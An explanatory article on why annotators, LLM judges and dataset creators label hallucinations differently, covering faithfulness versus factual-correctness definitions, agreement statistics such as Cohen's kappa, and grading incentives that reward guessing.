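# Why annotators, LLM judges and dataset creators disagree about what counts as a hallucination

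## How a hallucination label is made and how agreement is measured

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated text that reads well but lacks a proper basis, such as an invented quotation or a date that appears nowhere in the document the model was summarising. The word comes from psychology, where it means a perception without an external stimulus. Researchers disagree about what counts as a proper basis for generated text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave what they considered the most inclusive and standard definition, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and noted that usage varies by task.

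Developers count hallucinations to compare models, and researchers use labelled outputs to test detectors, which are programs that flag hallucinations automatically. A detector's score therefore depends on who labelled the test data and what rule they followed.

Suppose a short news item reads, "The Forth Bridge will close to trains this weekend for repainting. The railway bridge, near Edinburgh, opened in 1890." A language model summarises it as, "The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890 and became a World Heritage Site in 2015, will close to trains this weekend for repainting." The bridge did become a World Heritage Site in 2015, but the news item doesn't mention it.

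A labeller who checks for faithfulness, meaning that the source supports every claim in the text, will mark this summary as a hallucination. One who checks for factual correctness, meaning that the text makes no false claims about the world, will pass it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares these two rules for question answering and finds that they give different labels only when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. They give the same label when the answer is wrong, right with nothing added, or right with a false detail added. In FaithBench, a dataset of model-written summaries, annotators could also label an addition "benign" if world knowledge supported it but the article did not contain it (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025).

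So the same sentence can count as a hallucination, a harmless hallucination, or not a hallucination under different rules, even if nobody has misread anything. Each rule suits some purpose. A company whose assistant must answer only from the company's documents has reason to object to the World Heritage detail, since the next unsupported detail may be false, but someone who asked a trivia question would probably welcome it.

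### Who decides what

Three parties help produce a label. The dataset creator chooses the outputs, the reference they are checked against and the labeling rule, and later merges the votes. Annotators are people who read the outputs and apply the rule. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the annotators' job.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a dataset's creators decide before anyone starts labelling. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied passages or data, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Under its rules, a detail missing from the supplied material counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, such as the name of a local officer or the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The paper's reasons are that models often get such details wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and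 that RAG applications usually instruct models not to add unsupported facts. The dataset also marks such details "implicit_true", so that people using it for other purposes can treat them differently. Under this rule the Forth Bridge summary is a hallucination, even if an individual annotator disagrees.

Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields, at $25 an hour. Each annotator saw the source material with six responses to it, highlighted the hallucinated words and sorted them into four types: evident or subtle conflicts with the source, and evident or subtle additions with no basis in it. Two annotators labelled every response independently, and where they differed considerably, their labels went to a third review, known as adjudication. The subtle additions include inferred details and sentiments that go beyond the source. Annotators had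 to judge for themselves whether a phrase was a fair paraphrase or an inferred detail, and two conscientious people can disagree about that.

It helps to separate the criterion, which is the property a label is meant to record, from the operational definition, which is the rule a labeller actually applies. The dataset creator may write down the criterion, but the operational definition depends partly on the annotator's own unwritten judgment.

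More of the labelling rule is written down when the judge is an LLM. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to check summaries against news articles, and their prompt defined hallucination as "information that is not supported by the article." The models had to return a reason and the exact words at fault, or "none". A summary was labelled hallucinated if the model returned any words at fault. The definition doesn't specify how closely an article has to support a paraphrase, so that is left to the judge.

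A scoring threshold can also serve as an operational definition of hallucination, though nobody may have meant it as one. Many tests of detectors automatically label an answer by how closely it resembles a short reference answer, often using ROUGE-L, a score for overlapping word sequences. Valjakka and colleagues list the cut-offs that earlier papers used. One counted an answer as correct above 0.3, and others required 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 is correct in one paper and a hallucination in another.

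Dataset creators then combine the annotators' votes into one label. Some take the majority, and others label a text free of hallucinations only if every annotator does. Using LLM judges avoids some of this work and is becoming more common. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) found one hallucination paper from 2023 that used an LLM judge and 40 from 2024, about 5% of that year's hallucination papers.

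### How far the definitions differ

Two audits from 2024 looked for a common definition of hallucination and did not find one. The broader audit, *AI Hallucinations* by Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), searched fourteen databases, from medicine to computer science, covering January 2013 to October 2023. It found 3,753 records, of which 333 defined the term or took a definition from another paper. Within machine translation alone, papers defined it as fluent but irrelevant output, fluent but inadequate output, or abnormal output unrelated to the source. In computer vision, it was once a positive term for sharpening a blurred image by adding plausible pixels.

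Some of the collected definitions would disagree about whether the Forth Bridge summary contains a hallucination. A 2019 definition covers a model that adds information with no grounding in the input, so it includes the World Heritage detail. A 2021 definition covers the tendency to generate false statements, so it excludes the detail, which is true.

For the other audit, *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers in natural language processing (NLP) and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews both audits, they too documented drifting definitions, and also a gap between what researchers mean by the term and what affected users experience.

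Such audits have limits. Maleki and colleagues had to narrow several searches to keep the reading manageable, and cut the Google Scholar results from 17,000 records to 89 by requiring exact phrases. More importantly, definitions can vary across fields without causing disagreement within a dataset. Translators and doctors, for example, may define the word differently but each apply their own definition consistently.

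Schmidtová and colleagues studied 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. The definitions differed in what the text must agree with (the input, outside knowledge or itself), in whether a claim must contradict that reference or merely be unverified to count as a hallucination, and in how many kinds of error they separated. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and in 11 the researchers could not tell what the annotators had checked against. Five papers gave no definition. In one set of instructions, the clean score was for outputs with "no stuff that is not factual". Only six evaluations gave annotators examples, so many annotators must have decided for themselves what counted as a hallucination.

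This gap remains in more recent work. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title. About 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, although neither faithfulness nor factual correctness includes confidence or plausibility as a condition.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. This raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare, because two people who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without agreeing on a single hallucination. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label, then

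$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and it can fall below 0. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 items and two labellers, A and B.

| | Hallucinations rare | Hallucinations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the item | 2 | 42 |
| Neither flags it | 82 | 42 |
| Only A flags it | 8 | 8 |
| Only B flags it | 8 | 8 |
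| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the left-hand case, each labeller flags 10 items in 100. Two people flagging at random at that rate would both flag an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. The observed agreement of 84% is only 2 points higher, out of a possible 18, and 2 divided by 18 is 0.11. In the right-hand case, each labeller flags half the items, so chance agreement is 50%, and the observed agreement is 34 points higher, out of a possible 50.

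Statisticians call the left-hand pattern a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to items falling overwhelmingly into one category, either because the category really is that common or because one labeller favours it. Kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high, as in a case included in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Moving the two shared flags in the left-hand column to "neither" would keep raw agreement at 84% but lower kappa to about −0.09.

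The low figure is fair as a measure of how well the labellers agree about hallucinations. In the left-hand case, they flagged 18 items between them and agreed on only 2 of those. The figure is unfair as a measure of how much the dataset would change if B replaced A, because most of the labels would stay the same.

In a real example from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), human annotators and two LLM judges decided whether 130 readouts from a tool called GoalScope were faithful. One judge matched the humans on 96.2% of the readouts and the other on 93.8%, a difference of three items, but their kappas were 0.69 and 0.18. Nearly all the readouts were faithful, and the gap in kappa comes from the eight that the humans had not accepted. The better judge also rejected six of these, while the other rejected only one. Kappa revealed a real weakness that raw agreement had hidden, but it depended on just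 eight items. If the weaker judge had rejected two more of them, its kappa would have been about 0.48.

As models improve and hallucination labels become rarer, kappa can fall even if annotators agree just as often, which makes them look less reliable. Niu and colleagues report that their two annotators were consistent on 91.8% of responses, and that 43.1% of all responses ended up with a hallucination label. If each annotator flagged about that share, kappa would be around 0.83. For GPT-4, a stronger model than most in the collection, the share was only 13.7%. With the same raw agreement and each annotator flagging about 13.7% of responses, kappa would be about 0.65.

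Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction for any number of labellers, and it can handle missing labels and labels that form a scale. Rare labels also distort it, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside both statistics.

Comparing raw agreement with kappa makes sense only if both cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, went with a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to the correction for chance, but much of it probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people scored as ties. They describe the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Chance agreement would then be near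 a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.78.

Schmidtová and colleagues studied 64 evaluations, 27 of which gave no figure for agreement between annotators. A high figure applies only to annotators who follow the same rule. The guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) treat a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if the response expresses uncertainty. Two annotators who followed them reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 on the responses of 17 models. Both would still disagree with an annotator who counts every wrong answer as a hallucination.

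### Three explanations for disagreement

A low kappa doesn't show why labellers disagree. They may hold different definitions of hallucination, as with the World Heritage detail. Atasoy and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the conflicts they saw between people and LLM judges. If they are right, disagreements should cluster on particular kinds of claim, especially those that are unsupported but true, and the labeller with the broader definition should usually be the one flagging them. Giving all labellers the same definition should then remove much of the conflict.

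Labellers may also miss errors. If the summary had said that the bridge opened in 1980, that would be a hallucination under both faithfulness and factual correctness, but an annotator on the fortieth summary of the day could easily miss it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compare a subtle hallucination in a long text to a needle in a haystack, which even the most vigilant annotators may miss. An annotator who missed an error should change the label when a colleague points it out, without changing their definition of hallucination.

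A case may also be ambiguous under any definition. If the summary had said that the bridge would close "for repairs", a labeller would have to decide whether repainting is a repair. Neither closer reading nor a choice between faithfulness and factual correctness would settle that, so disagreement over such cases should persist. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that low agreement can reflect this kind of ambiguity rather than poor work. *FaithBench* (Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower agreement when borderline labels are included.

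All three can occur in the same dataset, and a changed label does not always show which one was involved. An annotator who reverses a verdict after reading an LLM judge's explanation may have noticed an error or adopted the judge's definition.

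## Unsupported by the source or false about the world

Most labelling rules are based on one of two definitions of hallucination, one concerned with faithfulness and the other with factual correctness. Each definition arose from particular tasks and makes sense for them.

### Anything the source does not support

The older definition comes from machine translation. In 2018, Lee and colleagues made small changes to sentences before feeding them to a translation system, and some of the translations became fluent text unrelated to the original sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the original notion to this work. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested for such cases automatically with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. A system had hallucinated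 if its translation scored at least 20 before the change and at most 3 after it.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied hallucinations that arise without any tampering. These include "detached" translations, which are unrelated to the source, and "oscillatory" ones, which repeat the same words. None of these classifications depend on whether the translation is true about the world, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

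In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries with a much stricter standard. They count a summary as containing a hallucination if it includes anything, even a single word, that the document doesn't support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are exempt. Translation researchers had mostly used the word only for output completely detached from the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes hallucinations as much rarer in translation than in summarization or question answering, possibly because translation gives a model less freedom. The stricter standard for summaries probably explains some of that difference too.

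Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC news articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. A summary counted as containing a hallucination only if all three marked at least one of the same words. By that measure, 77% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations, and the rate for models ranged from 73% to 79%.

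The journalists had written their sentences as introductions, which often included true details that the rest of the article didn't repeat. The second stage of the study gives good evidence for the definition, even though it looks too strict when it counts most BBC introductions as containing hallucinations. Annotators checked the models' unfaithful summaries against the articles, Wikipedia and Google. Of the best model's summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful, and only 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong, so for those models a lack of support was a strong sign of falsehood.

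That figure probably understates how many single additions were true. The annotators judged each summary as a whole, and it counted as true only if all three agreed. In one example from the paper, a model correctly added the year of a London mayoral election, which the article omits, but renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin. That error made the whole summary false, so the correct year was not counted. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much hallucinated content agreed with world knowledge and could give readers useful background.

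An unsupported claim may also become a poorer sign of a false one as models improve, if better models add more true details. In the BBC study, 7.8% of the best model's summaries were unfaithful but true, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the other three models. The best model was also the only one trained first on large amounts of general text.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers who define hallucination by the source usually divide it into two types. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of the survey's examples, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The same article mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine without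 naming a country, so a summary that says China has begun such trials contains an extrinsic hallucination, even though the claim could well be true.

An intrinsic hallucination is usually an error under both definitions, provided that the source is right. An extrinsic hallucination can be an error under one definition but not the other, because some are false and others are true but unsupported by the source. The World Heritage detail in the Forth Bridge summary, for example, is unsupported but true.

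The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations depends on the definition. Maynez and colleagues had earlier based it on where the material came from. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misuses terms or concepts found in the document, and an extrinsic one adds something new. In their example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. They count "President Obama" in a summary as an intrinsic hallucination because it combines material from the article in a way the article does not support. Under the survey's wording, it would be extrinsic because the article doesn't contradict it.

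van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, objects that the extrinsic category mixes different faults. Suppose the source data describe a restaurant as Italian and cheap. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" keeps all of that and adds a detail. "A veggie restaurant" adds the same detail and drops everything else. Both are extrinsic hallucinations, though a diner looking for cheap pasta would find only the first description useful.

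### Why a reader might want true additions flagged

The case for the source-based definition is strongest when readers rely on a summary as a record of a document's contents. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports of thrombectomies, operations that remove a clot from a blocked artery. Hallucination rates were 23% to 25%, and one model described two vessels that the report never mentioned. Someone checking that summary can't use an encyclopedia to find out whether the surgeon treated those vessels. They usually have only the report, so they can establish only that it doesn't mention the vessels.

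Even if the surgeon had treated them, the summary would still mislead a doctor into assuming that the operating notes recorded the treatment, and the doctor might rely on a record that doesn't exist.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI legal research tools, separates correctness, meaning that the answer is accurate, from groundedness, which concerns how the answer relates to the sources it cites. A tool can state the law correctly but attribute it to an unrelated case. A lawyer who copied that answer into a brief would be citing the wrong authority.

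*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that there may be no single, undisputed "legal ground truth" to compare an answer with, particularly when the question calls for interpreting and reconciling rules. Two lawyers can still try to determine whether a summary of a judgment is faithful to it by reading the judgment.

A hallucination is not necessarily a fault. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that were true and improved the summary, though they acknowledged that researchers had not agreed how much background knowledge a summary may use. They used the label for claims that came from outside the document, so someone still has to decide whether to accept each one.

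The approach gives odd results when the source is only a prompt. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* counts a real person's email address as a hallucination when a model reproduces it from its training data, because the address is not in the source text. Most people would call that a privacy breach, and probably not a hallucination, since the address is accurate.

### Any false claim about the world

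A source-based definition needs a source, and someone who asks a chatbot an open question usually supplies none. Van Deemter points out that it is then difficult to say what input the model is supposed to be expressing. A checker has to judge whether the answer is true instead.

At first, researchers made this change without rewording the old definition. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* observed that work on question answering mainly treated world knowledge as the "source", so a false answer was unfaithful to its source. Liu and colleagues describe how the meaning then widened as models improved, until many papers used "hallucination" for fluent but factually wrong content. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, gives the general meaning as "plausible yet nonfactual content".

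Other researchers kept both meanings and gave them separate names. A widely cited survey by Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into "factuality" and "faithfulness" types, and *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels each answer for both. The benchmark has no source documents to check answers against, so its annotators use the faithfulness label for answers that misinterpret the question. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes a medical taxonomy that lists outdated medical facts and distortions of the supplied context as two of seven categories of hallucination.

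This definition is appealing because it matches what people asking questions want to know. It also suits the references in question-answering datasets. A news article is a fairly full account of its subject, so if a summary contains something the article lacks, there is reason to wonder where it came from. But a reference answer is often only one or two words long, just enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the reference is "Paris" and the model adds that the city lies on the Seine, this isn't suspicious just because the reference doesn't mention the river. The extra detail looks harmless and may be useful.

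The drawback is that someone has to know what is true. Van Deemter gives the example of a political essay, where it is unclear who could say what is objectively true. The legal disputes described in *Caveat Lector* are another example.

Literal truth may also be too low a standard. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes a computer-written basketball report that praised a player for leading the Grizzlies and then said that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This standard seems right for readers, but it makes labelling harder because annotators must predict what readers will infer.

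Sometimes a labeller can tell that a text is false without knowing the facts. Reiter mentions a summary of a medical consultation which states that the patient has no family history of bowel issues and that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of the two statements must be wrong, even if the labeller doesn't know which.

### Training data as the reference

A third option is to check what the model says against the text it learned from. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) lists the training corpus, the prompt and the facts of the world as things a legal answer can be inconsistent with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around checking against the training data, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with either that data or the input, and treats factual errors as a separate problem.

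Their examples use the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that Tokyo hosted the latest Games. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, because Paris had since hosted them, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A model that answers "Cape Town" has hallucinated, since Cape Town has never hosted the Games. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the Games were in Paris.

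Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality for two main reasons. First, testing factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to choose and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the input are fixed for any given model. Second, the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure would prevent the Cape Town answer without adding to its knowledge. Correcting the Tokyo answer requires newer information, which a developer can supply by letting the model retrieve documents.

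The second reason is stronger, because the training data are also hard to use as a standard. They contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Van Deemter noted this problem for anyone who treats all the data behind a response as its input. Bang and colleagues avoid it by accepting a claim if any part of the training data supports it. By that rule, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is not hallucinating. They accept this awkward result, so they class TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions, as a test of factuality.

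Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the models' training data, assuming that most advanced models had learned from it. In one of their three new tests, an LLM writes 5,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and an LLM judge checks the tested model's answers against them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined to answer 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. A wrong answer that a model had learned from another website would count as a hallucination here, although the written definition excuses it. In practice, the test measures whether a model correctly answers questions whose answers it has probably seen.

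Another test breaks long answers into claims and checks each against Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues deliberately left out web searches, so a true claim that the model learned elsewhere counts as unsupported. This is close to a faithfulness rule with Wikipedia as the source. The remaining test is closest to the stated criterion. Its questions are about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Any description of the shop is a hallucination, because the training data can't contain information about a shop that doesn't exist.

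*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this distinction, taking its source-based cases from the RAGTruth dataset and the others from HalluLens. But the distinction also added another meaning to "extrinsic", which already had several. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024), a paper on legal writing, had used the word for conflicts with outside sources and facts. The table applies four versions to the World Heritage detail, assuming the detail was in the model's training data.

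| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | The World Heritage detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the source | Adds material from outside the source | Extrinsic |
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Contradicts the source | Source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| *Gaps or Hallucinations?* | Conflicts with the prompt or earlier text | Conflicts with outside sources or facts | Neither |
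| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |

The survey and HalluLens share a lead author, Ziwei Ji, but they classify the detail differently. A researcher who pooled "extrinsic" labels from datasets built on these definitions would be counting different things together.

### The two rules as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues state the two main definitions formally for question answering. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the set of reference answers, and *c* any single claim in *a*. The expression *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 marks a hallucination. In slightly simplified notation, the faithfulness rule is

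$$\text{Faith}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \not\models c \text{ for some } c \text{ in } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This flags an answer if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. The factual-correctness rule is

$$\text{Fact}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } c \text{ in } a \text{ is checkable and false, or has } R \models \neg c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

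The factual rule flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is both false and specific enough to check, such as a name or date. The faithfulness rule also flags every other claim that the reference doesn't support, including true ones.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Answer | How its claims compare with the reference and the world | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
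|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | The reference supports it | 0 | 0 |
| "Lyon." | The reference contradicts it | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | The date is absent from the reference and false | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | The river is absent from the reference and true | 1 | 0 |

The two rules disagree only about the answer that mentions the Seine. The faithfulness rule treats that answer the same as the one with the false date, because the reference mentions neither detail. Both rules apply to the whole answer, so a correct capital doesn't make up for the false date. "I am not sure" would pass both rules because it makes no claim about France.

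The faithfulness and factual rules also give different results for claims that nobody can check. The faithfulness rule flags "Paris, the most romantic city in Europe" because it goes beyond the reference, but the factual rule passes it because the addition is a matter of taste.

If the reference is correct, the faithfulness rule flags every answer that the factual rule flags, because a correct reference can't support a false claim and a consistent one can't support a claim that it contradicts. Two labellers who apply the rules perfectly should therefore disagree only on answers that the faithfulness labeller flags and the factual labeller doesn't. How often they disagree depends on how much the model adds. They may never disagree if it answers every question in one word, but they will disagree on nearly every correct answer if it adds a true sentence of background each time. Valjakka and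 colleagues also gave LLM judges the two definitions, and the judges' labels changed substantially with the definition.

### When the source is wrong

The one-way pattern does not hold if the source contains an error. Suppose the news item had misprinted the Forth Bridge's opening year as 1899 and the summary repeated it. A labeller checking for faithfulness would pass the summary because it matches the news item, but one checking it against the world would flag it because the bridge opened in 1890. If the model had silently corrected the year, the first labeller would mark the date as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the news item, and the second would accept it.

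The factual rule flags the repeated misprint only if "true" means true about the world. Valjakka and colleagues use "true" more narrowly, to mean correct under their annotation procedure, in which annotators looked beyond the reference only when it didn't settle a claim. An annotator following that procedure would find 1899 in the source and mark it correct. The difference matters little for trivia questions if the answer keys are reliable, though Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA. It can decide the label for summaries of news reports or medical notes, where the source may well be wrong.

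Some tests deliberately use sources that are wrong. FaithEval, which Bang and colleagues include in HalluLens, has about 4,900 problems, some of them based on passages that contradict common knowledge. The model has to answer from the passage, so a true answer that contradicts it counts as wrong. Models often fail by answering from common knowledge instead. That is a fault in a tool that summarises witness statements, which should report what a witness said even if the witness was mistaken. In a chatbot answering health questions from a web page full of errors, the same behaviour would protect the user.

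## Whether a hallucination must be a confident error

Neither the faithfulness rule nor the factual rule depends on how sure an answer sounds. If someone asks when the Forth Bridge opened, "1980" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1980" contain the same wrong date. The *Halluscoring 2026* guidelines, among others, would call only the plain "1980" a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues argue for this narrower use, defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. They count a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. Their main reason is that a wrong answer is more dangerous without a hedge to warn the reader to check it. They also think that requiring a hallucination to be plausible is no longer enough, because current models write fluently by default and nearly everything they produce is therefore plausible.

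Most hallucination papers don't require an error to be confident or plausible. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 35% of papers did, while 40% counted any factually incorrect output, however confident. Another 21% counted output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicted itself. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the audit lists HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error, although that paper treats factual errors as a separate problem from hallucination.

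Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new definition. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work did so. The sample is small, and the answers don't quite support the narrower definition, because "uncertainty" in the survey covered both the doubts a model expresses and the uncertainty researchers estimate, for example from the probabilities the model gives to words. An author could want to distinguish hallucination from estimated uncertainty and still call "maybe 1980" a hallucination.

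### Why models guess

Separating confident errors from expressed doubt matters because models often give answers without the knowledge to support them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

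Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into such a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If half the test statements are valid and half are random errors, then

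$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>judge</sub> is the share of statements the model misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that misjudges 10% of statements should get roughly 20% or more of its own statements wrong.

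Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a program with a fixed list of answers that said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

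Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, an abstention scores the same as a mistake, and a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

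They propose telling the model how confident it must be and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A guess that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model should abstain.

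Kalai and colleagues' account of grading is an argument about incentives, and they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the models guessed less. The argument is still a good reason to record abstentions separately from wrong answers, because two models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess.

The paper gives less support to the idea that a hedged wrong answer isn't a hallucination. In its mathematics, any response containing a plausible falsehood is an error, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish degrees of uncertainty. They call sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", though they prefer it to sorting them only into right and wrong.

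### Asking the same question in other words

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors by whether the model can answer correctly when someone rephrases the question.

1. Ask the original question and compare the response with the reference answer. If it is correct, the question needs no further label.
2. Ask the same question in about ten other wordings that add no hints.
3. Mark each response as correct, as an expression of uncertainty, or as a committed wrong answer.
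4. Label the question according to the whole set of responses.

Suppose the model gives 1980 as the year the Forth Bridge opened, when the correct year is 1890. If it answers "1890" to any other wording of the question, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The term comes from a psychology experiment in which people who knew that Noah built the ark still answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If the model gives a confident wrong date every time, the error is a *confabulation*, a clinical word for false memories that fill a gap. If it never gives the right date but expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, and the error doesn't count as a hallucination.

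In symbols, let *c*<sub>0</sub> be the original prompt, *C* the set containing that prompt and all its variants, and *r*(*c*) the response to prompt *c*. Then

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{no hallucination} & \text{if } r(c_0) \text{ is correct} \\ \text{semantic illusion} & \text{if } r(c_0) \text{ is not correct but some } r(c) \text{ is} \\ \text{expressed uncertainty} & \text{if no } r(c) \text{ is correct and some } r(c) \text{ is uncertain} \\ \text{confabulation} & \text{if every } r(c) \text{ is a committed wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

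The division is meant to be practical. If a model answers correctly once the question is reworded, a developer may be able to fix the error with little effort, whereas a confabulation probably requires retraining or an outside source of information. Among the 91 audited papers, 15% concluded that models needed new knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether a different prompt would have been enough.

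Kim and colleagues wrote 30 wordings of each question to find out how many the test needs. They combined these with several instructions, such as "Output only the answer", and with five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Labels based on about ten wordings agreed with those from the full set at a kappa of about 0.8. The labels also varied less than the text of the answers. When one Llama model answered the same questions under different settings, its text was identical only 34% of the time, but the label was the same 85% of the time.

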